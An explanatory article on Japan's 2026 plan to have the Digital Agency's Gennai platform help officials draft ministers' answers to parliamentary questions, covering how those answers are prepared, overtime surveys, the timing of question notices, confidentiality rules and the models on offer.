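# Japan's use of AI to draft answers to parliamentary questions

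## The announcement and what a Diet answer is

On 3 April 2026 Hisashi Matsumoto, Japan's digital minister, told a parliamentary committee that the government would use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help draft its answers to lawmakers' questions. Japan's parliament, the Diet, is made up of the House of Representatives and the House of Councillors. A Diet answer is the spoken reply that a minister or senior official gives there, normally from a text that ministry staff have prepared. On 30 October the Digital Agency, which builds and runs the government's shared digital systems, opened a prototype drafting app to government staff. The agency plans to have the app in full service for the Diet session that begins in January 2027.

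Matsumoto was answering Masaaki Waki, of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, in the House of Councillors Budget Committee. The news agency Jiji Press reported the reply that day in *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*, but did not give the wording of Waki's question. The article gave two reasons for the plan: to reduce the burden on officials and, in Matsumoto's words, to "use AI to tackle human resources shortages". He also said, "I want to be among the first to use it."

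Heavy workload and scarce staff are related complaints, but a drafting tool helps more directly with the first. Jiji Press listed the preparation of Diet answers among the main causes of overtime that, for thousands of officials, exceeds 100 hours in a month. An app that takes an hour off a draft eases that burden the same night. In its March slides on the coming rollout of its AI platform, *今後のガバメントAI 源内 の展開* (2026), the Digital Agency attributed the shortage of workers to a low birth rate and an ageing population, and argued that public bodies therefore cannot keep up their services without AI. It repeated the point about civil servants in particular in *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), an August briefing for a panel on the future of the civil service. Faster drafting helps with the shortage only indirectly, either by letting the same staff get through more work or by making the job one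 that fewer people leave or avoid. The second effect would not be visible for years.

Matsumoto's April statement was also meant to promote the use of AI. He said that the government would "take the lead", in line with a policy the Cabinet had already adopted. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the government's AI strategy headquarters to make full use of Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI platform for government staff, and to open it to at least 100,000 of them from May 2026. Four days later the Cabinet adopted a basic plan under which the government would use AI first in order to promote its use across Japan. The Digital Agency added in its March slides that government use should encourage private investment. Wide use of AI is an aim in its own right under this policy, so judging the drafting app by the hours it saves applies a stricter test than the policy does.

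In Jiji Press's account, Matsumoto did not name the system, give a starting date, or explain who would check the drafts or how much time the government hoped to save. The Digital Agency has since provided most of these details, though the time saving is still unknown. It has published a schedule and stated that officials will finalise the answers and make the policy decisions, as News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* reported in November.

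### Who asks and who answers

In Japan's parliamentary system, the Cabinet is responsible to the Diet. The constitution obliges ministers to appear when either chamber requires them to answer or explain. Lawmakers question them in plenary sittings and, at greater length, in committees. Questions range most widely in the Budget Committees, where members can raise almost any subject, including how officials write the answers, because the budget covers every ministry.

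No minister can remember the details of every programme in the ministry, so lawmakers and officials prepare in advance. A lawmaker tells the government what he or she will ask by sending a question notice. If the notice is vague, officials hold a question meeting with the lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff to clarify it. They then write the answer and prepare for follow-up questions. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes this work as essential but heavy on skilled staff time. The process gives the lawmaker a reply with some substance, but it puts officials on a deadline, since they can hardly start before they know the question and must finish before the sitting.

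In late May, Mizuho Umemura, a lawmaker from the opposition party Sanseito, asked Matsumoto in a plenary sitting of the House of Councillors how much he had used generative AI for that day's answer. "This answer was also drafted by Gennai," he replied, according to Digital Today, a Korean outlet that relayed a report by the Japanese site ITmedia. He explained that his staff had prepared the draft with Gennai and checked the facts, and that he had given the final review and approval. He said it was difficult to put a number on AI's share of the whole process.

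Matsumoto had kept his promise to be an early user five months before the agency released the drafting app to government staff, so AI drafting in the ministries began before October. The app was new because it was built around the whole job, from analysing the question to checking the draft.

### Why later answers have to match

A minister who answers in the Diet speaks for the government, and the Diet publishes the minutes. Any lawmaker can therefore quote an answer back to the same minister or a successor months or years later. The answer binds the government politically more than legally. A government can change its position, but it then has to admit and defend the change. It also has to explain itself if it contradicts an earlier answer by accident.

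In May, for example, Matsumoto told the chamber that staff check the facts in his Gennai drafts and that he approves the text himself. If a later digital minister read out a false figure and then conceded that nobody had looked at the draft, a lawmaker could point out that this contradicts Matsumoto's answer. The questions would then shift from the figure to the contradiction.

Much of drafting is therefore looking things up. The Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), a guide to one of its older apps, notes that officials often refer to past questions and answers when writing a draft. This suits AI in one respect, because the ministries have a large body of earlier text on the same subjects. It also makes small errors serious. A draft that changed "the government will consider a subsidy" to "the government will introduce a subsidy" would read smoothly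 but announce a new policy.

### Spoken answers and written replies

Lawmakers can also question the government in writing, and the replies are a different kind of document. According to Jiji Press's *Written Questions to Govt Down 90 Pct in Japan Lower House* (2026), any member, from the ruling parties or the opposition, may submit a written question while the Diet is in session. The government should reply in writing within seven days of receiving it, and the Cabinet approves the reply.

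Because the Cabinet approves a written reply, its exact words carry the authority of the whole government. A spoken answer goes through fewer steps before it reaches the record. One minister or official delivers it, may depart from the prepared text, and may face a follow-up question a minute later. The speaker can sometimes correct a mistake in the same sitting, whereas a mistake in a written reply has already passed through the Cabinet. But officials have had days to find a mistake in a written reply, while those preparing a spoken answer may have had one evening.

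Spoken questions also far outnumber written ones. In the special session that ended in July 2026, lawmakers submitted 42 written questions in the House of Representatives and 112 in the House of Councillors. The House of Representatives figure was unusually low. Jiji Press counted 352 there during the ordinary session of 2025, and linked the drop to the defeat of many opposition lawmakers in the February election. For spoken answers, the Cabinet Secretariat's personnel bureau surveyed the part of the special session when the Budget Committees were sitting, from 27 February to 7 April. The survey covers 1,585 question notices, according to *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun). The comparison is rough because a notice and a written question are different units of work, but ministries handled about ten times as many notices in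 under six weeks as they received written questions in the whole session.

The app appears to be designed for spoken answers, though its name leaves this unclear because the Japanese word for an answer, *tōben*, applies to both spoken and written replies. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describing the agency's material, reports that the app follows the standard sequence of work from the question notice through the question meeting to the draft and the likely follow-up questions, after which a minister or other speaker delivers the answer. The description does not mention written questions. Officials could presumably consult the same past answers when they write a reply for the Cabinet, but the agency has announced no plan to draft such replies with the app.

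### Language models and hallucination

The drafts come from a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model responds to an instruction by producing text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Officials can supply documents such as past Diet answers with the instruction, which makes a relevant reply more likely but does not guarantee that the model will follow the documents.

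A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. It arises because a false sentence can sound as likely as a true one. A draft might, for example, cite a past answer, with a date and committee, that no minister gave. The Digital Agency warns of this risk in its material on the app and, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports, tells staff to check drafts against the source documents rather than adopt them as they stand.

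Invented material is more dangerous in a Diet answer than in most office work because the answer is entered in the minutes. Once a minister has read out an invented precedent, it is on record as a real government statement, and the next official to search for past answers will find it.

### From the statement to full service

The Diet's ordinary session opens each January, the Cabinet can call an extraordinary session later in the year, and a special session follows a general election. Matsumoto made his statement in the special session after the February election. The agency is testing the prototype in an extraordinary session and plans full service for an ordinary one.

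| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | The Digital Agency announces a large-scale trial of Gennai. |
| 3 April 2026 | Matsumoto tells the Budget Committee of the House of Councillors that AI will help draft Diet answers. |
| April 2026 | Development of the drafting app begins, with NTT Docomo Business as contractor. |
| 28 May 2026 | The agency announces the launch of the wide Gennai trial, for about 180,000 staff across all ministries. |
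| 14–16 July 2026 | Junior officials try the drafting app at a workshop in the agency. |
| 5 October 2026 | The 222nd Diet session, an extraordinary session of 69 days, opens. |
| 30 October 2026 | The agency releases the prototype to government staff. |
| January 2027 | The ordinary session opens, with the app planned to be in full service. |

The May trial and the October app are easy to confuse because both are associated with a figure of about 180,000 people. In May the agency opened the whole Gennai platform to that many staff, as it had set out in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). The drafting app is another tool on that platform, and only some of those staff ever write Diet answers. The figure measures how many people have access to Gennai and doesn't show how many have drafted an answer with the new app.

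The schedule leaves officials a little over six weeks to test the app on real questions. The 69-day session began on 5 October and runs to 12 December unless the Diet extends it, and the prototype arrived on the session's 26th day. During those six weeks the agency wants to learn whether the app is effective, how easy it is to use and how good its output is, and to revise it before the ordinary session. Jiji Press reported the same plan on 2 November in *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026). In early December, the prototype's release was still the latest entry about the app in the list of announcements on the agency's page *Government AI GENAI*, and the agency had announced no change to the January date.

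## How officials prepare an answer, and where the time goes

The drafting app is a new part of a procedure that usually keeps ministry staff at work past midnight before a committee sitting. *国会対応業務に関する実態調査 結果* (2023), by the Cabinet Secretariat's Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, lists the steps in order: question notice, question meeting, assignment to a division, drafting, agreement and approval, printing, and a briefing for the minister. For an earlier survey, *国会に関する業務の調査* (2016), the bureau asked 17 ministries who does each task. Those figures are ten years old, but they cover the waiting and the support work, which the bureau's surveys since 2022 leave out.

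### From the notice to a division

The Diet's committee staff relay lawmakers' question notices, according to the cross-party study group on AI and democracy in *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026). In 2023, more than half of notices were sent by fax, a group of civil servants campaigning for better working conditions reported in *国会業務等の更なる効率化に向けた提言* (2023). A fax cannot reach several people at once or anyone working from home, and someone has to retype it before colleagues can search the text.

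In each ministry, one office, such as the general affairs division of the minister's secretariat, directs the Diet work. It cannot tell which divisions it will need until every lawmaker due to speak has sent a notice, so staff have to stay. In 2016, 10 of the 17 ministries normally kept all their bureaus on standby from the end of the working day at 18:15 until the last notice came. Budget Committee sittings make the wait worse because they concern every ministry. One official complained in the Cabinet Secretariat's *職員からの提案意見（国会関係業務）*, an undated collection of staff suggestions, that a single missing question keeps contact staff across the whole government waiting.

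On the evenings that the bureau surveyed in 2016, fewer than half of the standby staff in drafting divisions went on to work on an answer (44.5% in April and 37.3% in May). By late 2018, all 17 ministries had limited standby to the bureaus likely to be needed, judging by the next day's committees, speakers and notices, as the bureau found in *国会に関する業務の調査・第３回目* (2018).

Once a notice arrives, the directing office sends an official from the division closest to the subject to the question meeting. In the bureau's example, the notice comes at 17:50 and the meeting starts at 18:30. The campaigning officials wrote that lawmakers' offices often call in officials on many different topics for the same time, and that some officials stand in the corridor for close to an hour. Some offices mark a notice "no enquiries", so the drafters have to guess what the lawmaker wants, and the answer may miss the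 question.

The official returns from the meeting and enters the question in the ministry's list, and the directing office assigns it to a division. In 2016, ministries on average received the last notice at 20:41 and assigned the last question to a division at 22:40. Officials spent those two hours on the question meeting and on sorting questions, and did almost no writing. By 2018, nine of the 17 ministries had partly fixed this delay by having the official either register the question at the directing office before going back to the division or phone it in so that a colleague could register it.

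### From the draft to the minister

A finished answer is short but comes with a good deal of supporting material. For 14 April 2026, the Justice Ministry's Judicial System Department (司法法制部) prepared an answer for the House of Representatives Committee on Judicial Affairs, where the opposition lawmaker Chinami Nishimura was asking for the justice minister's view of vacancies among assistant judges. The spoken text makes three points: courts need adequate staff; recruiting assistant judges is a matter for the Supreme Court, so the minister will refrain from giving a view; and the courts will presumably keep trying to hire suitable people. The department attached the number of vacancies for each of the past five years, a committee resolution of April 2025, and an earlier justice minister's answer on the subject from March 2023. Someone had to find all of this material to make sure the short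 answer was right.

In 2016 the average ministry prepared 49 answers on the eve of a sitting, and the busiest prepared 122. Each answer took about one writer, 0.9 of an assistant for work such as compiling reference material, and 0.9 of a person to copy and carry papers, so writers made up little more than a third of the people involved. The drafting app affects the work of writers and assistants but hardly affects the copying and carrying.

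A ministry also cannot predict its workload from the timetable. The bureau plotted the length of each lawmaker's slot in autumn 2022 against the number of answers officials wrote for it, including answers to questions they only expected. Slot length accounted for about 5% of the variation in the number of answers. Officials might write a handful of answers for a half-hour slot, or two dozen.

When a question touches more than one ministry, the drafters have to agree the text with colleagues elsewhere, who have their own superiors to satisfy. If the officials cannot agree, their managers settle it between themselves. In a staff questionnaire from late 2022, which the bureau reported in August 2023, only about a fifth of officials who had done Diet work said that this happened in their workplace. The Digital Agency's design for the app leaves negotiation between ministries to people.

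Inside the ministry, the draft goes from the division to the bureau's senior officials, then to the directing office and the minister's secretaries. Any of them may change it. The Foreign Ministry moved part of this process to Microsoft Teams, where the drafter posts a file, alerts the next superior and sees the revisions as they are made. A Digital Agency official recalled that under the old e-mail system, ten minutes away from the desk was enough to lose track of an answer. The economy ministry set time limits, counted from receipt of the list of questions, of an hour and a half for the secretariat's approval, three hours for approval by the minister's secretary and four hours for delivery. That same autumn, ministries took an average of seven hours from when staff could start on the last answers to when everything was finished. If both periods start at about the same time, ministries that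 kept to the economy ministry's four-hour limit would have finished just before midnight instead of at 02:56.

Staff then print the answers and add index tabs, or load them on a tablet if the ministry uses one. Some officials still have to brief the minister after the last answer is ready, sometimes early the next morning. Ministers are also hard to reach because all of them attend some committee sittings from start to finish, whatever the questions, and many never speak. The campaigning officials said this pushed briefings into the evening.

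### Six surveys since 2022

The bureau has timed this work in six surveys since autumn 2022. *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果* (2025) describes the design, which has changed little. The 2025 survey covered all 26 central government bodies and their answers in the Budget Committees and the committees that oversee each body. It excluded plenary sittings and the committees on house management and discipline. For each lawmaker's slot, the ministries reported when the committee had fixed the sitting, when the notice came and how officials held the question meeting. For each sitting day, they reported when staff could begin the last answers and when they had finished all the answers. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 surveys took place in weeks when the Budget Committees were sitting. The three earlier surveys did not follow that rule, so comparisons with them are weaker.

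On average in 2026, work on the last answers could start at 18:28 the day before the sitting, and all answers were ready 6 hours and 59 minutes later, at 01:27, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the bureau's results. Of 1,585 notices, 101 (6.4%) came after 18:00 on the day before. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the bureau's reports of August 2023, January 2024 and June 2024, all titled *国会対応業務に関するデータ集計 結果*.

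| Survey period | Last answers could start | All answers done | Interval | Notices | After 18:00 the day before | Average notice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov–10 Dec 2022 | 19:54 | 02:56 | 7 h 02 min | 864 | 56 (6.5%) | 12:18 |
| 15 May–21 June 2023 | 18:26 | 01:42 | 7 h 16 min | 1,227 | 39 (3.2%) | 11:04 |
| 13 Nov–13 Dec 2023 | 18:26 | 01:31 | 7 h 05 min | 1,022 | 26 (2.5%) | 11:14 |
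| 5 Feb–31 Mar 2024 | 18:18 | 00:48 | 6 h 30 min | 2,500 | 173 (6.9%) | 12:01 |
| 4 Feb–31 Mar 2025 | 18:32 | 01:48 | 7 h 16 min | 2,358 | 96 (4.1%) | 11:30 |
| 27 Feb–7 Apr 2026 | 18:28 | 01:27 | 6 h 59 min | 1,585 | 101 (6.4%) | 11:40 |

The seven-hour interval runs from the last start to the last finish, so it does not measure how long one answer takes or how late a typical official stays. An official whose question arrived at noon may have gone home by eight, while a colleague was still waiting for a secretary's approval at one in the morning. The interval includes research, writing, agreement, approval and waiting. The bureau has not published a breakdown, so it is hard to say how much of that time a drafting tool could affect.

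The average notice time of 11:40 is calculated over all notices, while the average start time of 18:28 is calculated over sitting days and counts only the last answers each day. The gap of almost seven hours therefore doesn't measure how long ministries wait before starting work. If a ministry receives nine notices at 9:30 and a tenth at 19:00, the average notice time is 10:27, but staff cannot start on the last answer until after 19:00, however promptly they work.

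The bureau's method widens the gap further. In its surveys up to 2025, it counted any notice received before 9:30 on the previous working day as if it had arrived at 9:30. Half of the notices in 2025 came at least two days ahead, so a large share of the times averaged were set to 9:30. In autumn 2022 the bureau also averaged only the notices that arrived from 9:30 on the previous working day onward. That average was 14:27, compared with 12:18 for all notices, but even the later time is a poor guide to when the last notice of the day arrived.

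The 2026 figures also need some caution. Prime Minister Takaichi spent much less time than recent predecessors in the Budget Committees' intensive deliberations, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan PM's Presence at Diet Deliberations Drops Sharply* (2026). The opposition had also lost many seats in the House of Representatives. But ministries received only slightly fewer questions, with about 40 notices per calendar day during the 2026 survey and 42 during the 2025 one. The finish time was 21 minutes earlier in 2026, which could be due to the slightly lighter load, early use of Gennai or chance.

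### Overtime and the shortage of staff

In fiscal 2024, 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month, and 7,118 averaged more than 80 hours a month over a period of two to six months, according to Jiji Press. The figures come from the National Personnel Authority, which oversees civil service pay and recruitment. Japan treats both levels as thresholds for the risk of death from overwork. The same person can appear in both counts, so the two cannot be added together. The figures also do not separate overtime spent on Diet answers from overtime spent on budgets and legislation. Even a perfect drafting app would therefore eliminate only part of this overtime, and nobody has estimated how much.

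The "staff shortages" that Matsumoto gave as the other reason in April stem from difficulty in hiring and keeping staff. The total number of staff has not fallen. The government had 268,179 regular employees in 2020 and 270,874 in 2024, according to the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房). In August 2024 the National Personnel Authority called recruitment "critical", in a report that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) reprinted. Applications for the career-track examination had begun to rise slightly after reforms to the test, but remained more than 25% below their fiscal 2012 level. The campaigning officials cited a record low of 26,319 applicants for the general-service examination in 2023, and a rise in resignations among younger staff.

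The evidence suggests that work on Diet answers drives people away, but doesn't isolate its effect. *令和６年度における人事管理運営方針* (2024), the bureau's personnel policy for the year, cites staff surveys in which officials who wanted to leave early named both long hours and too little sense of growth. Many also thought the ministries did too much inefficient or unnecessary work. A tool that takes over some of the searching and retyping might ease these complaints, though junior officials also learn their policy field by digging through old answers. Pay matters as well. In the overview of its 2026 recommendations, the National Personnel Authority (人事院) proposed raising monthly pay by an average of 15,056 yen to match the private sector, with 9,500 yen more for new recruits. It also planned to help more ministries cut overtime above the 100-hour limit. Because of these other measures, it will be hard to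 attribute any recovery in applications in 2027 to the AI tool.

### Late notice and late scheduling

Many officials would say that AI addresses the wrong part of the problem, because it can't make lawmakers send their questions sooner. In undated suggestions that the Cabinet Secretariat collected, officials asked for deadlines to be enforced, for lawmakers who miss them to be publicly named, and for permission to treat late questions as never asked or to answer them later in writing.

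In 1999 the parties agreed that lawmakers would in principle give notice of their questions by noon two days before a sitting. In 2014 they replaced this with a promise to try to give notice promptly, which they repeated in the House of Representatives in 2023 and 2025. The Constitutional Democratic Party, then in opposition, set out this history in a memo, *「衆議院における『質問通告』の期限について」メモ* (2025), to rebut the belief that the noon deadline still applies. It argued that a two-day deadline makes no sense when committees often decide only the day before that they will sit. It said its own members send Budget Committee notices by noon the day before, and that the government had never complained. Under the 2023 agreement, which sets no specific hour or penalty, the party of a lawmaker whose notice comes extremely late should look into the reasons and try to take whatever steps are needed.

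The surveys partly support the party's defence. In 2025, 55 of the 96 notices that came after 18:00 were for committees that had fixed the sitting only the day before. In 2024 it was 100 of 173. Late scheduling also made late notices more likely. Among notices that came on the eve of a sitting or later in 2025, 14% came after 18:00 when the committee had scheduled the sitting that same day, and 5% when it had scheduled it earlier. For 2024 the shares were 32% and 8%. But the spring 2023 survey shows no such pattern, with only 4 of 39 late notices for sittings fixed the day before. In every survey at least 16 lawmakers, and in some surveys dozens, had two days' warning and still sent their questions in the evening.

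The best evidence of how much the timing of notice affects when officials finish comes from the change between autumn 2022 and spring 2023. The average start moved 88 minutes earlier and the average finish moved 74 minutes earlier, so staff kept nearly all of the time gained. The change came before the House of Representatives' agreement of June 2023, which the parties concluded one day before the spring survey ended. The bureau's *参・予算委員会における最終答弁作成着手可能時刻* (2023) shows the shift as early as March in the House of Councillors Budget Committee, where the start moved from 19:13 to 18:24.

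Since then, the start time has stayed between 18:18 and 18:32 in five surveys, while the finish time has varied by a full hour. The earliest finish, 00:48, came in 2024, when the share of late notices was highest. In autumn 2023, when that share was lowest, staff finished at 01:31. The differences in finish time must therefore come mostly from what happens inside the ministries after the questions arrive, which is where a drafting tool could help.

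The objection is right about the size of the possible gain but wrong to treat drafting time as fixed. If ministries could start the last answers at noon and still needed seven hours, they would finish by seven in the evening. If instead the app, optimistically, cut the interval in half, they would finish at about ten. But with earlier notice, drafting may take longer, because people tend to use the time they have. When the bureau included sittings that followed a weekend or holiday in its 2022 figures, the average interval grew from about seven hours to almost ten, though this presumably includes time when staff were asleep.

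### Remedies that need no AI

The officials who campaigned in August 2023 made six proposals, none of which would require AI and most of which would cost little. They wanted committees to set their dates earlier, only the relevant ministers to attend, e-mail to replace fax and paper, more question meetings to be held online, "no enquiries" to end as a general practice, and entry to the Diet buildings to be quicker.

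Progress since then has been uneven. In 2024, 313 of the notices that came on the eve of a sitting or later were for committees that had fixed the sitting only that day. In 2025 the figure rose to 385, although the total number of notices fell. The share of notices handled in online meetings fell from 10.4% in spring 2023 to 8.8% in 2024 and 5.2% in 2025. Late at night officials mostly use other methods, such as the telephone. In 2025 they held only one online meeting for the 96 notices that came after 18:00.

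Ministries have had more control over their own procedures, but they have been slow to change those too. In the late 2022 questionnaire, answered by 3,495 officials with experience of Diet work, 27.3% said their workplace had cut the number of printed copies and 20.3% said it had removed steps from the approval chain. Only 17.1% reported using digital tools to prepare answers. The bureau published these results alongside the spring 2023 survey and has not repeated the question in later surveys.

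Reducing attendance is the most political of the six proposals. In October 2026 Fumitake Fujita of the Japan Innovation Party, a coalition partner, told the Budget Committee that Japan's prime minister had spent 72 days in parliament in 2022, compared with 50 in Britain and 13 in Germany. He proposed leaving all but the largest questions to other ministers. Speaking for the opposition parties, Keiichi Koshimizu had already rejected any cut in the time that the prime minister and Cabinet spend before committees. Nihon Jiji Shimbun covered the dispute in *国会改革の小委、首相の国会出席は議題に並ばず* (2026). Fewer appearances would save officials work but would also give lawmakers fewer chances to question the people in charge, a drawback that earlier notice and faster drafting don't have.

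On 7 July 2026 the cross-party group, with members from seven parties, proposed that the Diet consider an electronic system for question notices. The system would record the content and time of each notice. It would replace the relay through committee staff but keep their role in preventing mistakes. The group also asked for less fax, better online meeting rooms in lawmakers' buildings and simpler entry for officials, who may have to queue at reception if they are not wearing a civil servant's badge. It did not propose a deadline for notices, but a reliable record of when each one arrived would make it much easier to enforce a deadline or to publish the names of late lawmakers, as some staff have wanted.

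A House of Representatives subcommittee took up the proposals in October and chose three groups of topics: electronic petitions and the use of AI by the chamber's own staff; tablets, and monitors to show speaking time; and the publication of committee handouts. The notice system is not among them. The subcommittee had met five times by 11 November, for a total of 128 minutes, but 114 of those were spent in informal talks that do not appear in the official record, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone argued for including the notice system. Shunichi Mizuoka, who leads the Constitutional Democratic Party, has opposed shorter attendance by the prime minister. Eiichiro Washio, a senior Liberal Democrat on the chamber's steering committee, said that changes the parties can agree on would begin with the ordinary session in January.

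## The government's AI platform and what officials may put into it

The drafting app is one of more than 40 tools on Gennai. At the Digital Agency, officials open the list of apps from a link on the internal portal page. Some apps do general office work such as chat, translation and transcription. Others are for government tasks. One is for researching legislation, another is for correcting official prose, and the search app finds past Diet answers. In the chat app, officials choose which language model to use.

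Ministries need a platform of their own because their staff may not, in principle, enter confidential material into public chat services. The government's guideline on generative AI, published by the Digital Agency, applies this rule to any cloud service that the public can join by accepting standard terms. Staff need permission to use such a service even for material that is not confidential. A Diet answer is usually confidential to some degree until it is delivered, so without Gennai most drafting with AI would break the rule.

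### Where the text goes

Digital Agency staff built Gennai on sample code from Amazon Web Services (AWS). When an official submits an instruction, the app may first search a ministry's own files or a shared government collection of laws, white papers and official gazettes. It then sends the instruction and any passages it finds to a language model and displays the reply. In slides from September 2026, the agency said that this processing takes place in Japan, that the data stays there, and that its contracts bar model suppliers from training on what staff enter or receive. Later versions of the models should therefore not reproduce officials' drafts for other users.

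The platform runs on the Government Cloud, which consists of commercial services under government controls. In November 2025 the Digital Agency's cloud chief listed four American suppliers (AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and said that a Japanese one, Sakura, was preparing to join in April 2026. Cloud services that handle confidential information should in principle have passed a government security assessment called ISMAP. Under the guideline, that assessment can cover the cloud company's AI platform without covering each model on it. A pass is therefore evidence about how well the service protects data, but not about whether a model's answers are true.

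Officials' chats are not private, despite the ban on training. Under the guideline, ministries are to keep logs of inputs, outputs and access, and its template for staff rules includes a warning that users may have to hand over what they typed. A chat that colleagues share for their work can also become an official document under the public records law. If an official tries out politically awkward versions of an answer in Gennai, someone may later read them.

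### Confidentiality level 2

Gennai accepts information up to "confidentiality level 2", the middle of three levels in the government's common cybersecurity standards. Level 2 covers information that a ministry could probably withhold under the law on access to government documents but does not need to handle as a secret document. The law's grounds for withholding include personal privacy, business secrets and harm to frank discussion inside the government, and the last covers a good deal of Diet work.

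| Level | Diet material that would normally belong there | May it go into Gennai? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published minutes, statutes, white papers, an answer already given in an open sitting | Yes |
| 2 | A draft answer before the sitting, notes from a question meeting, unused replies to follow-up questions, a company's unpublished figures | Yes, if the ministry's own rules allow it |
| 3 | A secret document setting out Japan's position in a negotiation | No |

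Ministries classify each document themselves, so the table can only show the likely classifications. Level 2 often covers ordinary paperwork. For example, an explanatory paper for ministries on the government's earlier AI rules, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024), is labelled "confidentiality level 2" and restricted to government staff. A text's level can also change. An answer becomes public once a minister has read it out in an open committee, though the notes behind it may stay at level 2 for years.

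The guideline does not apply to systems that handle state secrets, protected economic security information, secret documents, or other sensitive material on national security and public order. This exemption leaves the use of AI on such systems to other rules rather than forbidding it. The platform's own limit at level 2 keeps secret documents out of Gennai.

The limit should cause little trouble for most answers, since a minister cannot read a secret aloud in an open sitting. It causes difficulty when the background papers are secret. If a lawmaker asked about the range of a new missile, officials could ask Gennai to polish a reply in which the defence minister declines to discuss capabilities, but they could not give it the secret paper that shows which details would be damaging. They would have to compare the draft with that paper themselves, which is probably the most important check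 on such an answer.

Each ministry decides what its staff may enter, up to the limit. In its May slides, the Digital Agency described level 2 as the rule for its own staff and left other ministries to follow their own. Two ministries working on a joint answer could therefore have different rules for the same draft. Personal information needs extra care at any level. Under the template rules, staff are to check that the system permits personal information and enter no more of it than the task requires, so an official answering a question about one family's benefit claim would normally leave out the names.

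### From 1,200 users to a trial for 180,000

The Digital Agency began using Gennai internally in May 2025, and about 1,200 of its staff had access. In January 2026 it started a trial in 19 ministries and agencies. The trial had only a few hundred users in all, according to AiSeek's *「源内」、全府省庁約18万人を対象に大規模実証へ* (2026), a summary on a news site.

The figure of 180,000 for the trial that began in May is the number of eligible staff. In March, the Digital Agency defined this group as all head-office staff of 39 bodies and some of their regional staff. Japan has about 590,000 national public employees, so fewer than a third are eligible.

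On 29 May, the day after the launch, about 100,000 people could open Gennai. The other 80,000, including staff of the defence, education, health and economy ministries, were to follow from June. All four ministries have to answer questions in the Diet. After the drafting app's release, the Digital Agency's English page on Gennai still said that about 180,000 staff "are expected to have access" during the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

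The first 100,000 also included people outside the ministries. Supreme Court staff got access in April and the secretariat of the House of Representatives in May, so some House staff use the same platform as the officials who draft answers to members' questions.

From fiscal 2027, each ministry must pay for Gennai from its own budget. Ministries can also use the agency's published code to run their own copy, for which they are responsible.

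### Which models Gennai offers

In November 2025, users of the chat app could choose between Amazon's Nova Lite and two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Digital Agency's list of 20 February 2026 added Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, according to the agency's slides for that month, the app also offered the larger Claude Opus 4.8 and no longer offered Sonnet 4.5. The selection was more powerful than in November, but all the models still came from Amazon and Anthropic.

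The agency announced a collaboration with OpenAI on 2 October 2025. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、職員向け「源内」にOpenAIの最先端LLMを活用したサービスを追加へ* (2026) reports that the agency decided to add a service based on an OpenAI model for its own staff, while joint work on apps for other ministries was only a possibility to explore. AiSeek found no starting date. The agency's lists of chat models from November 2025 to August 2026 include none from OpenAI.

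The platform has added Japanese models more slowly. PLaMo, by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, has translated between Japanese and English since December 2025. In May 2026 the agency signed contracts with five companies for general-purpose models: NTT Data (tsuzumi 2), SoftBank (Sarashina3 mini), NEC (cotomi v3), Fujitsu (Takane 32B) and Preferred Networks (PLaMo 2.0 Prime). On 10 July some ministries began testing, on a Japanese cloud, whether these models suit government work. The agency planned to invite bids in November for models to buy in fiscal 2027.

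The Digital Agency has not published which model runs the drafting app. A Claude model is a reasonable guess, given the models Gennai offers. A Japanese model is also possible, because the app's developer, NTT Docomo Business, belongs to the same corporate group as NTT Data, which makes tsuzumi 2. The app may also use different models for different steps. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a good or bad result in the prototype comes from the app's design or from the model, or whether the agency changes the model between the trial and January.

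### The guideline and the Gennai Standards

The guideline dates from May 2025. The government revised it on 12 June 2026, and most of the new version took effect on 1 September. Under it, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, normally the official in charge of digital policy or their deputy. The officer writes the ministry's rules for staff, arranges training, handles serious AI errors and reports about once a quarter to an advisory board of outside experts and officials.

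The officer also decides whether a use of AI is high-risk. The screening sheet covers whether a mistake could have serious consequences, who will use the system, and whether officials judge the output before anyone acts on it. The drafting app poses less risk on the last two points, since its users are officials who are supposed to check the text. But many Diet answers involve sensitive policy fields or demand a full explanation of how a decision came about, and the guideline lists both among the tasks where a mistake could be serious. If the app were rated high-risk, the ministry could still use it but would have to report its purpose and safeguards to the advisory board, which could then give advice.

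Ministries may draw this line in different places. At the board's March meeting, a member named Naganuma warned that ratings would vary if the government left the meaning of "serious" to individual AI officers, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026). The secretariat answered that there were still few high-risk projects and that it would refine the test as real cases came in. That answer is reasonable for rare uses, but less so for an app meant for every ministry. A single published rating for the drafting app would prevent ministries from rating it differently.

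On 20 October 2026, ten days before the prototype came out, the Digital Agency issued a second set of rules, the Gennai Standards. They apply only to this platform and divide duties among users, managers in the ministries and the agency's developers. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) describes them in detail. Users must check AI output before it goes into an official document. They may not use unapproved AI services for convenience, and should not pick a more powerful model than the task needs, since the government pays by the amount of text processed. Developers must keep audit records that nobody can alter.

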